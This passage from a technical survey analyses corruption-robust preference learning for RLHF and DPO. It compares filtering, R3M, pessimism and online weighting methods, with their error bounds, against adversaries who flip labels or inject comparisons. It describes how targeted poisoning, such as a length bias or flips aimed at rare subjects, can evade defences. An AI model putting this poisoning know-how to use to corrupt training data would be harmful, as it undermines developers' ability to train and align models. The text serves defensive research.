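Flipped labels do less damage here because each flipped comparison still has a length difference of only 0.05. If the attacker instead flips 100 labels among 10,000 evenly split comparisons of this kind, the fitted weight is about 0.8. Trimming again removes only comparisons in which the shorter response won, which raises the weight to about 1.2.

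The spectral filter can find the added comparisons only after the data is rescaled. The added comparisons raise the variance of the length differences from 0.0025 to about 0.0125. If the variance of the accuracy differences is 0.25, accuracy is still the direction of greatest variance, even though it is not corrupted. Whitening fixes this by multiplying each $v$ by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is an estimate of the clean matrix $\mathbb E[vv^\top]$. If the estimate is accurate, clean data has a variance of about 1 in every direction after whitening. The corrupted comparisons then lie 20 standard deviations out along the length direction, which raises the variance there to 5.

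The estimate $\hat\Sigma$ must itself be robust. An ordinary covariance estimate would include the corrupted comparisons and give length a variance of 0.0125. Whitening with this estimate would make the variance 1 in every direction, which would hide the attack.

Results for linear regression, where responses are numbers instead of preferences, show that this difference between corrupted labels and corrupted features is not specific to one algorithm. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) considers an adversary who may rewrite the responses of a random share $\varepsilon$ of the data points. As the dataset grows, the error of the paper's algorithm approaches order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ times the noise level, without any assumption that the features are well spread.

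They then prove that no algorithm can match this if the adversary may also alter the features of those points. If a feature is zero in all but a small share of the clean data, the adversary can turn zeros into ones and attach the opposite responses until positive and negative weights on the feature explain the data equally well. An adversary that can corrupt only responses can create the same ambiguity if it may choose which ones to corrupt. Strong contamination allows that choice, so even a guarantee against label corruption alone needs well-spread features.

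### The full estimator and its error bound

The full procedure of Mandal and colleagues splits the comparisons at random into three equal parts. It computes the robust covariance estimate from the first part, whitens and filters the second before applying trimmed maximum likelihood to it, and reserves the third for training the policy.

They assume uniform coverage, with a mean squared feature difference of at least $\xi L$ in every direction, where $L$ bounds the length of the feature vectors and $\xi$ is at least $5\varepsilon$. With enough data, the parameter error is then, with 95% probability, at most of order

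$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\xi}\,\exp\!\Big(2L+\sqrt{\log(10/\varepsilon)}\Big).$$

If $\xi$ and $L$ are treated as constants, the error is of order $\varepsilon\exp(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)})$, which is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is very small. This expression is 0.014 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, below $\sqrt\varepsilon = 0.032$, but 0.28 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, above $\sqrt\varepsilon = 0.22$.

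The dimension does not appear in the bound, but it limits $\xi$. If feature vectors have length at most 1, their differences have length at most 2, so the mean squared length of the differences is at most 4. With 384 directions, the least covered one has a mean square of at most $4/384\approx 0.01$, so $\xi$ is at most 0.01. The condition $\xi\ge 5\varepsilon$ then allows a corruption fraction of at most 0.2%. At that fraction the bound is about 26, ignoring its unspecified constant. Mandal and colleagues assume that $\theta^*$ has length at most $\sqrt{384}\approx 19.6$, so setting every weight to zero would give a smaller error bound.

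A short calculation suggests that ordinary logistic regression also has a similar bound. The pull of a comparison is never longer than its feature difference. If the learner discards comparisons whose feature differences are longer than clean data allows, the adversary can shift the average pull by at most order $\varepsilon L$. The proof by Mandal and colleagues uses a lower bound on curvature of order $\xi L e^{-2L}$. Dividing the shift by this curvature gives an error of order $(\varepsilon/\xi)e^{2L}$, with no further filtering or trimming. The main reason to use the more complicated estimator therefore comes from mean estimation, where filtering replaces $\sqrt d$ with $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

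The method also needs a lot of data. The main theorem requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, about 150,000 in the running example. But the covariance algorithm needs a number polynomial in $d^t$, where $t=\log(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $t$ is about 3 and $d^t$ is about 57 million, while Anthropic's helpful–harmless dataset has about 170,000 comparisons. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

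### R3M: a shift for every comparison

Bukharin and colleagues developed a cheaper method, R3M, which works with neural networks and adds almost nothing to the cost of training. It learns the reward together with the shifts $\delta_i$ in their corruption model, one for each comparison. With $z_i$ as the margin of the labelled winner, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\sigma(z_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|.$$

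The second term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, the same device that the lasso uses to set most coefficients in a regression to exactly zero. A small shift reduces the first term at a rate of $\sigma(-z_i)$ and costs $\lambda$ per unit. The shift therefore stays at zero unless $\sigma(-z_i)$ exceeds $\lambda$. The best value has a closed form,

$$\delta_i=\max\!\Big(\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-z_i,\;0\Big),$$

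so training alternates between setting the shifts by this formula and taking a gradient step on the reward model. The same method works for DPO if $z_i$ is the difference in implicit rewards.

Substituting the best shift back into the R3M loss caps each comparison's weight in the gradient at $\lambda$, so the weight becomes $\min(\sigma(-z_i),\lambda)$. For language models, Bukharin and colleagues tried $\lambda$ of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. At 0.75, a label that contradicts the model by 3 ($z_i=-3$) has a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.95. Labels that contradict it by less than about 1.1 keep their usual weight, so early training is identical to ordinary DPO.

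In several control tasks, the chosen $\lambda$ was 0.1. At this value, every comparison with a margin below 2.2 has a positive shift, including all those where the model gives both options about equal probability. The shifts therefore no longer identify just a few outliers.

R3M gives no protection in the length example. Once the model has learned from the corrupted comparisons, their margins are positive, so their shifts stay at zero and the weight on length is again about 2.0. The capped loss is also convex in the margin, and Chen and colleagues prove that in linear regression, the error of any method that minimizes a convex loss can grow with the range of the clean responses. Their own algorithm avoids this. The result does not apply directly to preference labels, which have only two values.

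### What the R3M guarantee requires

The theorem for R3M treats the reward as a table with $m$ entries, one for each prompt-response pair. If $s$ of the $n$ comparisons have non-zero true shifts, the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps is at most of order $(s+m)/n$. With 2,000 table entries and 100,000 comparisons, up to 2,000 outliers leave the order of the bound unchanged. If the share of outliers is fixed, however, $s/n$ stays constant as $n$ grows, so the bound does not shrink to zero.

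The constants are again large. If the true shifts can be as large as 3 and the squared rewards in the table add up to at most 1, outliers in 1% of comparisons add more than 1,000 to the bound, although the limit on rewards already keeps the squared error to at most 8.

The theorem establishes how much a limited number of shifts can harm an uncorrected fit. It does not show that R3M can identify outliers, although Bukharin and colleagues describe it that way. The theorem sets the penalty at $1/n$ in an objective that averages the log-likelihood over $n$ comparisons, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$ in the loss above. The weight $\sigma(-z_i)$ is always below 1, so the cap has no effect and every estimated shift is zero. At that setting, R3M is ordinary maximum likelihood, which Bukharin and colleagues do not point out.

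### Experiments with R3M

Bukharin and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, using several kinds of label error. Their "irrational" model, which reverses the labels of the pairs with the largest reward gaps, was the closest to an attack. R3M is well suited to these errors because a reversed label on such a pair should have a strongly negative margin. The table gives the average return of the trained policy, scaled so that 1 equals the return from training on the true reward.

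| Labels reversed | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, ordinary | Ant, R3M | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

R3M did better in eight of the nine settings, but both methods failed when 25% of labels were reversed. Many of the differences were smaller than the standard deviation across the ten random seeds. For HalfCheetah at 25%, the standard deviations were 0.25 and 0.29.

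The tuning also favoured R3M. The experimenters chose the settings with the highest average return for each method, but for R3M they also chose among nine values of $\lambda$. Taking the best of nine times as many runs would raise R3M's score even if the shifts had no effect.

Another test used labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model with all reward gaps divided by a temperature. At a temperature of 2, R3M raised the return on Ant from 0.67 to 0.85 and on Hopper from 0.41 to 0.65. These labels are noisier but not corrupted in the sense used here, since they fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly with rewards half as large.

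For language models, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the helpful–harmless dialogues and on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, without adding errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with the starting model's on 800 prompts, and the table gives the win rates in percent. For the filtering baseline, they trained a DPO model, removed the comparisons with low reward margins under it, and trained again from the start.

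| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| DPO with dropout | 61.9 | 53.9 |
| Filtering, then DPO | 55.1 | 62.6 |
| R3M with DPO | 64.1 | 62.1 |

R3M's win rate is a little over four points higher than DPO's on both tasks. With 800 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.7 points, so the differences are probably real. R3M also scored higher than DPO at every flip rate in a test with randomly flipped labels.

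R3M assigned positive shifts to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that both datasets contain wrong labels, and report that Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels that had positive shifts. But labels that reflect an honest minority preference could also get positive shifts and match Claude 3's choices less often, so the 10.8% is not an estimate of the error rate.

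### Light tails and rare subjects

How small an error filtering can guarantee depends on the tails of the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give the following orders of error for estimating a mean, evaluated here at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ with constants omitted. The first two rows assume a variance of 1 in every direction, and the last assumes a variance of at most 1.

| Assumption about clean data | Order of error | At ε = 0.05 |
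|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.09 |
| Exponential tails | $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 0.15 |
| Bounded variance only | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.22 |

The analysis of the preference estimator assumes the lightest of these tails. A developer can easily limit the length of feature vectors by rescaling them, but this does not make the data well spread in every direction. Suppose one feature difference is 1 or −1 in the 1% of comparisons that concern medical doses and zero in the rest. Its variance is 0.01, so whitening with the true covariance puts those comparisons 10 standard deviations from zero. Deleting them reduces the whitened variance along that direction from 1 to 0. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the filter's analysis requires that deleting any 1% of the clean data change the variance by at most about 0.05.

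A robust covariance estimator may then treat the medical comparisons as corrupted and estimate the feature's variance as close to zero. Whitening would move these comparisons even farther out, and the filter would discard honest data on a rare subject because it resembles corrupted data.

The distances that Im and Li measured between classes of statements show that language-model features reflect content, although they are not simple indicators of subject. If a type of content appeared in only a few comparisons and shifted their feature differences in a shared direction, those comparisons would form a small cluster to one side, like the attack in the mean-estimation example. But distances between class means do not determine how heavy the tails are. To test the assumption, a developer would have to whiten a trusted set of comparisons and count how many lie far out in each direction.

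*Robust Regression Revisited* (Jambulapati, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a guarantee without requiring light tails, assuming only that the features have bounded second moments. Its algorithm uses gradient descent but replaces the average gradient at each step with a robust estimate of the mean gradient. It needs only about $d/\varepsilon$ data points, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the dataset.

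For logistic regression, they add a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss and bound the distance from their estimate to the minimizer of the penalized loss on clean data. Let $\kappa$ be the larger of 1 and the ratio of the features' largest second moment to $\mu$. The error is of order $\sqrt{\kappa\varepsilon/\mu}$ if $\varepsilon\kappa^2$ is below a fixed constant.

This condition is hard to meet when some features vary much less than others. In the example with accuracy and length, the largest second moment is 0.25, so a penalty of $\mu = 0.0025$ gives $\kappa = 100$. Ignoring constants, the adversary may then control only about one comparison in 10,000. Raising $\mu$ to 0.05 raises this limit to about 4%. But the comparisons contain so little information about length that this penalty would shrink the weight on length to about 1% of its true value, even without an attack.

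## Policy guarantees under corruption, offline and online

A developer uses a reward estimate to choose a policy, so an error in the estimate matters only if it changes that choice. The most direct approach is to pick the policy with the highest average reward under the estimate $\hat\theta$. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the true parameter is $\theta^*$, the estimate of any policy's average reward is off by at most $\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$. The error can raise the chosen policy's estimated reward and lower the best policy's, each by up to this amount, so the suboptimality gap is at most $2\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|$.

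This bound is useful only when the estimate is accurate in every direction of feature space. In directions with little data, the estimate can be far off, and a policy that maximizes estimated reward tends to choose responses whose reward is overestimated.

### Pessimism

Pessimism is the standard approach when the learner cannot collect more data. The learner builds a confidence set, which is a set of reward parameters that very probably contains the true one, and rates each policy by the lowest average reward that any parameter in the set gives it. It measures that reward relative to a reference policy, because comparisons only determine differences between rewards.

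Suppose the confidence set puts the weight on accuracy between 4.8 and 5.2 and the weight on length between −1.5 and 2.5. Relative to the reference, policy A raises average accuracy by 0.3 and leaves length unchanged, while policy B raises accuracy by 0.2 and length by 2.

| Policy | Gain at the midpoint estimate | Smallest gain in the set | Largest gain in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.56 |
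| B | 2.00 | −2.04 | 6.04 |

A learner that uses the midpoint picks B, and a pessimistic learner picks A. The pessimistic choice has a guarantee that does not depend on the true value of length. If the set contains the true parameters, the chosen policy's true gain is at least its smallest gain over the set. That smallest gain is at least as large as A's, because the learner picks the policy with the largest smallest gain, and A's smallest gain is at most 0.12 below A's true gain. So the learner loses at most 0.12 compared with A, even if it chose some other policy. However, it may miss a better policy. For example, if length is worth 2.5 per unit, B beats A by about 4.5.

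Zhou and colleagues prove the general version. If $\Gamma$ is the radius of the confidence set, the gap to any target policy is at most

$$2\,\Gamma\,\big\|\bar\psi_{\mathrm{target}}-\bar\psi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big\|_{(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}},$$

where $\bar\psi$ is a policy's average feature vector, $\hat\Sigma$ is the matrix of feature differences in the data, and $\lambda$ is a small regularizer. The norm is large only if the target differs from the reference in a direction that the data covers thinly.

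Corruption makes the confidence set larger, because the set has to contain the true parameters even after the adversary has shifted the estimate. Mandal and colleagues include every parameter vector whose average log-likelihood differs from the estimate's by at most $6\varepsilon H\sqrt d$ plus a term that shrinks with more data. $H$ is the number of steps in a sequence of actions, which is 1 if a whole response counts as a single action.

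With 384 features, $H=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this margin is about 1.18, wide enough for the set to contain a reward of zero for every response. That reward gives each label a probability of one half, so its average log-likelihood is at most $\log 2\approx 0.69$ below the estimate's. No policy improves on the reference under the zero reward, so a pessimistic learner gains nothing by departing from the reference policy. To exclude the zero reward, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.006.

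### Three coverage conditions

Mandal and colleagues study agents that act over several steps in an environment whose transitions they have to learn. An attacker who edits the recorded sequences can distort the learner's estimates of the rewards and of what happens after each action. The method uses trimmed maximum likelihood to estimate the rewards. To deal with corrupted transitions, it calls a corruption-robust reinforcement-learning routine, which takes a reward and the dataset and returns a policy with an estimate of its value. For two of their three results, this routine is R-LSVI, a 2022 algorithm that works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of each action by robust regression.

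Reward estimation needs data that cover the differences between the features of the two sequences in a pair, while the routine needs data that cover their sums. If both responses in every pair had the same length, but length varied from pair to pair, only the sums would cover length.

Under uniform coverage, both the differences and the sums vary by at least a fixed amount $\xi$ in every direction. The reward estimate is then accurate everywhere, so the algorithm skips pessimism and runs R-LSVI directly on $\hat\theta$. For bounded features, the gap is of order

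$$\frac{H^3+\sqrt{Hd}}{\xi}\;\varepsilon\exp\!\big(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\big),$$

which is nearly linear in $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is very small. The requirement that $\xi$ be at least $5\varepsilon$ carries over from the reward estimate.

A low relative condition number $\alpha$ is a weaker assumption, under which the data must vary in every direction in which the target policy varies but can be sparse elsewhere. The reward estimate can be badly wrong in the sparse directions, so the learner has to be pessimistic. Mandal and colleagues look for the reward in the confidence set under which the best policy outperforms the reference policy by the least. A policy's average reward is linear in $\theta$, so the best achievable reward is a maximum of linear functions, which makes this a convex problem. The learner can solve it by moving $\theta$ downhill in small steps, provided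 it knows the slope.

R-LSVI returns only a policy and a value, not the slope. The algorithm therefore estimates the slope by moving $\theta$ a short distance $\mu$ in random directions and comparing the values. If corruption causes an error of $f$ in each value, the estimated slope is off by about $f/\mu$. A larger $\mu$ reduces this error but adds a smoothing error proportional to $\mu$. The best compromise is $\mu\approx\sqrt f$, which leaves an error of order $\sqrt f$. R-LSVI's error under this condition is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the final gap is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

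Mandal and colleagues avoid this loss with a new routine that also returns the slope. Since a policy's average reward is $\theta$ times its average feature vector, the slope is the average feature vector of the best policy. The routine solves a linear program by gradient steps, replaces each average over the data with a robust estimate, and returns the policy with its average features. The gap is then of order $\nu\sqrt\varepsilon\,H^2d^{3/2}$.

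The generalized coverage ratio $\nu$ is an upper bound on $\bar\psi^\top\Sigma_{\mathrm{sum}}^{-2}\,\bar\psi$, where $\bar\psi$ is the target policy's average feature vector and $\Sigma_{\mathrm{sum}}$ is the matrix of feature sums in the data. If the target writes as many long answers as short ones and its average length feature is zero, the condition on $\nu$ requires no data on length, whereas the relative condition number does. But thin coverage raises $\nu$ more than it raises the relative condition number, because $\nu$ uses the square of the matrix. Suppose the data has a mean square of 0.0025 for length and the target's length feature is always 0.1. Length then adds $0.01/0.0025^2=1{,}600$ to $\nu$, while the corresponding ratio in the relative condition number is 4. The condition on $\nu$ replaces only the requirement on sums, so the theorem still requires a low relative condition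 number for the differences.

The table shows only the number of comparisons each theorem requires and how each bound depends on $\varepsilon$, with all other factors set to 1.

| Condition | What the data must cover | Dependence on ε | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | Every direction | $\varepsilon\exp(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)})$ | 0.086 | 0.002 | polynomial in $d$, times $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
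| Low relative condition number | Directions in which the target varies | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.10 | $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | The target's average features, and the directions in which its feature differences vary | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.01 | $H^2d^4\nu^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

At 1% corruption, uniform coverage barely improves on $\sqrt\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, halving the bound takes a sixteenfold cut in corruption.

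Estimating the slope also takes many calls to R-LSVI. Mandal and colleagues give $H^{3/2}d^5/\varepsilon^3$ as both the required sample size and the number of calls. With ten features, one step and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is $10^{11}$ runs of the routine. With the routine that returns the slope, the number of calls grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. Both pessimistic algorithms rely on the best achievable reward being convex in $\theta$, which generally fails when the reward model is a neural network.

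Zhou and colleagues argue that the uniform-coverage bound should include a factor of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the logistic function's smallest slope, and that an error in an earlier version of the proof left it out. The 2026 version includes a factor of $\exp(2L)$, where $L$ bounds the length of the feature vectors. But the possible gaps also depend on the length of $\theta^*$, which may be as large as $\sqrt{Hd}$, so the objection still seems to apply.

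### Corruption of labels alone

Much simpler methods suffice when only labels are corrupted and there is one response per prompt. Zhou and colleagues use the corrected loss of rDPO without trimming or filtering. They obtain a gap of order $\varepsilon/(\gamma\xi)$ under uniform coverage and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ under a low relative condition number, compared with $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for Mandal's group in the latter case. The worse exponent therefore comes from the multi-step problem and the search for a slope, not from the coverage condition alone.

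The rate for uniform coverage follows from the earlier calculation for ordinary logistic regression, which divides the shift in the average gradient, of order $\varepsilon$, by the curvature, here $\gamma\xi$. Without a lower limit on coverage, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the gradient shift along any direction is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square feature difference in that direction. An adversary can reach this limit by corrupting the labels on a rare subject. If a feature differs by 1 in 1% of comparisons and by 0 in the rest, its root-mean-square difference is 0.1. Flipping all of those labels in one direction shifts the gradient by 0.01, which equals the bound $\sqrt{0.01}\times 0.1$.

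The same analysis covers DPO with log-linear policies, but under a stronger coverage condition. DPO has no confidence set, so it can move in directions the data covers poorly. Its bound therefore depends on the largest relative condition number in the policy class, not just the target's. Suppose the data and the target both have a mean squared length difference of 0.0025, but some policy in the class has 0.25. The ratio for length is 1 for RLHF and 100 for DPO, which multiplies DPO's bound by 10. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier proof that standard DPO cannot avoid this kind of dependence.

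When preference labels are flipped at random, with no adversary, Zhou and colleagues prove that rDPO achieves a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ even if the data does not cover every direction. Their result removes the $n^{-1/4}$ term from the original theorem.

### Privacy before or after corruption

When a privacy scheme flips labels at rate $\eta$ and an adversary also corrupts some of them, the bounds of Zhou and colleagues for pessimistic RLHF are, up to constants and logarithms,

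$$\text{corrupt, then privatize:}\quad \frac{\sqrt{d\alpha}}{\gamma}\left(\sqrt\varepsilon+\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{\frac dn}\right),$$

$$\text{privatize, then corrupt:}\quad \frac{\sqrt{d\alpha}}{\gamma\,(1-2\eta)}\left(\sqrt\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac dn}\right).$$

For DPO, the factor $\sqrt{d\alpha}$ is replaced by the limit on the norm of the policy parameters times the square root of the class-wide condition number. Under uniform coverage, the RLHF corruption term is $\varepsilon/(\gamma\xi)$ if corruption comes before privacy. If privacy comes first, the term is larger by the same factor of $1/(1-2\eta)$. One algorithm achieves all the bounds and doesn't need the order as an input.

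Correcting for the privacy flips enlarges any later corruption by the extra factor. The same factor reduces the share of labels an adversary must corrupt to hide a difference in preference rates. Without privacy flips, the adversary needs to corrupt a share $\varepsilon=0.2$ of the labels to make true preference rates of 70% and 30% look the same. If flips at $\eta=0.2$ come first, the rates become 62% and 38%, and $\varepsilon=0.12$ is enough. If the adversary acts first with $\varepsilon=0.12$, the rates become 58% and 42%, and the flips then move them to about 55% and 45%, which a large dataset can still tell apart.

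Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable under uniform coverage. They suspect that a better method could reduce it to its square root when coverage is not uniform. Their $\sqrt\varepsilon$ bound also does not match the best known lower bound, which is of order $\varepsilon$.

They tested the order of events with GPT-2 Large and 1,697 synthetic comparisons from GPT-4o, each between a riskier and a safer answer to a financial question. In every run, they also made a random tenth of the labels wrong. The table gives rDPO's win rate in percent against the supervised starting model, as judged by Llama 3 70B, and the standard deviation over five seeds.

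| Privacy flip rate | Corrupt, then privatize | Privatize, then corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 69.6 ± 5.1 | 65.4 ± 5.0 |
| 38% | 64.4 ± 2.8 | 58.6 ± 2.6 |

The differences have the predicted sign, though at a flip rate of 27% the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. The order also affects how many labels end up wrong. At a flip rate of 38%, about 40% are wrong when corruption comes first, because later flips correct some of the forced errors, and 44% are wrong when privacy comes first. No attacker chose which labels to corrupt, so the experiment does not test the theorem's worst case.

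### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the offline guarantees to several agents that act in a shared environment. Each record contains two joint sequences of actions and one preference label per agent, and an attacker may alter a share $\varepsilon$ of the records. Since the agents may have different objectives, there is no single best policy, and the goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The error measure is the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change.

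Under uniform coverage, the corruption part of the Nash gap is again nearly linear in $\varepsilon$, multiplied by the number of agents. Under unilateral coverage, a weaker condition, it scales as $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Unilateral coverage requires the data to cover one equilibrium and every policy combination that results when a single agent departs from it. Data on the target policy is enough for one agent, but with several agents, data on the equilibrium alone does not show what an agent would gain by leaving it, so the learner cannot verify that it is an equilibrium.

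Both algorithms are computationally intractable because they estimate the gap of every joint policy and return the policy with the smallest estimate. Even three agents that choose deterministically among five actions in each of ten situations have $5^{30}\approx 10^{21}$ joint policies.

Nika and colleagues therefore also consider coarse correlated equilibria, where a shared random device recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. A standard no-regret algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium of this kind at each step by gradually shifting each agent towards actions that would have done well so far. The corruption term stays at $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

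The running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed polynomial. It includes the term $(Md)^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ for $M$ agents and $d$ features. With four agents, ten features and natural logarithms, this term is about 24 million at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and over 100 billion at $\varepsilon=0.001$. Cleaner data takes longer to process because the theorem also guarantees a smaller error. The paper contains no experiments. Whether $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is the best possible rate without uniform coverage remains open.

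### Online learning with a limited number of flips

All these offline results depend on assumptions that the learner cannot check. They require an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, and their coverage conditions refer to the clean data, which the learner never sees. An attacker who adds comparisons can make a poorly covered feature look well covered. An online learner, however, chooses which responses to compare next, so it can collect the data it needs for coverage.

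Theorists measure online learning by regret, the reward lost over all $T$ rounds because the learner did not use the best response. Di and colleagues count the loss from both responses in each comparison and allow an adversary to flip up to $C$ labels.

A flip does the most harm in a direction where the learner has little data, because few other labels counteract it. The algorithm of Di and colleagues therefore reduces the weight of comparisons in such directions. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the weighted sum of $vv^\top$ over past comparisons, scaled by $\gamma$, plus a regularizer. The uncertainty of a new comparison is $u=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}v}$, and its weight in the likelihood is

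$$w=\min(1,\;a/u)$$

for some threshold $a$. Suppose $\Sigma_t$ has an entry of 400 for accuracy and 4 for length, and $a=0.1$. A comparison that differs by 1 in accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.05 and keeps its full weight. One that differs by 1 in length has an uncertainty of 0.5 and gets a weight of 0.2.

The product $wu$ limits how far one flipped label can move the estimate, relative to the learner's uncertainty. It never exceeds $a$, so all $C$ flips move the estimate by at most $aC$. Di and colleagues set $a$ proportional to $\sqrt d/C$ so that this total is no larger than the ordinary statistical error.

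The weight depends on the features of the comparison, so both possible labels for a pair get the same weight. As the learner gathers more comparisons about length, the weight of each new one rises towards 1. Outlier-discounting losses, by contrast, reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model, including honest minority judgements.

The online learner chooses pairs by adding an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward. This approach, called optimism, favors uncertain responses because the learner can find out how good they are by trying them. An offline learner avoids such responses because it can't test them.

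The resulting regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\gamma}$$

up to logarithms. Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for general preference models, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With ten features and a million rounds, $d\sqrt T$ is 10,000. A thousand flips add another 10,000, so up to that point corruption at most doubles the bound. If the adversary flips 1% of all labels, $dC$ is 100,000, and the average loss per round stays near 0.1, before the factor $1/\gamma$, however long training lasts. For a constant share of flips, the average loss is thus of order $d\varepsilon/\gamma$. That is linear in $\varepsilon$ without any assumption about coverage.

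The learner needs a value for $C$ to set the threshold. If it allows for $\bar C$ flips, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$ as long as the adversary makes no more than that, and otherwise there is no guarantee. Choosing $\bar C=\sqrt T$ leaves the order of the regret unchanged, but in a million rounds it protects against only 1,000 flips, or 0.1% of the labels. Di and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data cannot also keep its average loss shrinking when the adversary makes many more flips than $\sqrt T$.

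The factor $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and is about 405 if the parameter vector has length up to 3. For the logistic function, Di and colleagues remove it from the $\sqrt T$ term with a second algorithm. As learning proceeds, both responses in a pair get close to the best, so their reward gap is near zero, where the slope is 1/4, far above its minimum. The factor remains in the corruption term because the adversary can wait for pairs with a large gap. The new bound also contains a constant of order $1/\gamma^2$. With ten features and a parameter vector of length up to 3, it is smaller than the old bound only after more than a billion rounds, ignoring unspecified constants.

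### Risk-sensitive objectives

Average reward can hide rare disasters. Ni and Lai instead maximize the conditional value at risk, the average reward over the worst share $q$ of episodes. They use the same kind of uncertainty weight as Di and colleagues. When the learner knows the environment's transitions, the leading terms of the regret over $T$ episodes are

$$\frac d\gamma\sqrt{\frac Tq}+\frac{dC}{\gamma q}.$$

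When the objective is reward on the worst 5% of episodes instead of average reward, the statistical term is 4.5 times as large and the corruption term is 20 times as large. The objective gives each of the worst episodes up to 20 times its usual weight, and an adversary can aim its label flips at those episodes, whereas ordinary sampling error does not concentrate there in the same way. If the learner also has to estimate the transitions, the bound gains a term that does not depend on $C$, since the adversary can only change preference labels.

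In Ni and Lai's simulations of four kinds of attack, the weighted method had lower regret than an otherwise similar method without weights.

### Several imperfect sources

A limit on the number of flipped labels poorly describes annotators who are all slightly biased. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies $M$ sources, such as people, reward models or simple rules, that all label the same pair in each episode. Each source has its own probability of preferring the new behaviour to a reference, and over $T$ episodes these probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by at most $\omega$ in total.

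With $M$ sources and $T$ episodes, regret has a proven upper bound of order $\sqrt{T/M}+\omega$ and a matching lower bound, where $\omega$ is each source's bias summed over the episodes. More sources reduce the first term, which comes from random error, but not $\omega$, because all the sources may be wrong in the same way. Ignoring constants, the first term is 50 for 10,000 episodes and four sources. If every source is off by one percentage point in each episode, $\omega$ is 100, and increasing the number of sources to a hundred would only lower the total from 150 to 110.

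Pooling the labels without weighting them can be much worse than using weights. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an unweighted method has regret of order $\omega\sqrt T$, as long as this is below $T$. With $\omega=50$ and 10,000 episodes, that is 5,000, compared with 100 for their weighted method with four sources.

The budget $\omega$ must hold for any policies the learner runs, which is a demanding assumption when sources have fixed opinions. If one source is wrong by 0.1 on a single subject, a learner that kept returning to that subject would accumulate a deviation of 0.1 per episode, so $\omega$ would grow in proportion to $T$. The labels must also be independent given the pair, which rules out an adversary who sees the true labels before deciding which to change.

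### What online learning requires

Online guarantees require continuous access to annotators instead of the coverage assumption. The algorithm of Di and colleagues refits its estimate after every label and uses the updated estimate to choose the next pair, which a developer who buys a dataset once cannot do. Collecting labels in a few large batches falls between the two settings, and neither the offline nor the online theorems cover it directly.

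The online adversaries are also weaker in one respect, because they change only labels, while the attacker in Mandal and colleagues' work may also write the responses or alter their features. Regret adds up losses during training, so it can be low even if the final policy is worse than many of the earlier ones. A developer can get a guarantee for one policy by keeping the policy from a randomly chosen round, whose expected loss equals the average regret per round.

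## Worst-case bounds for DPO when an attacker chooses which labels to flip

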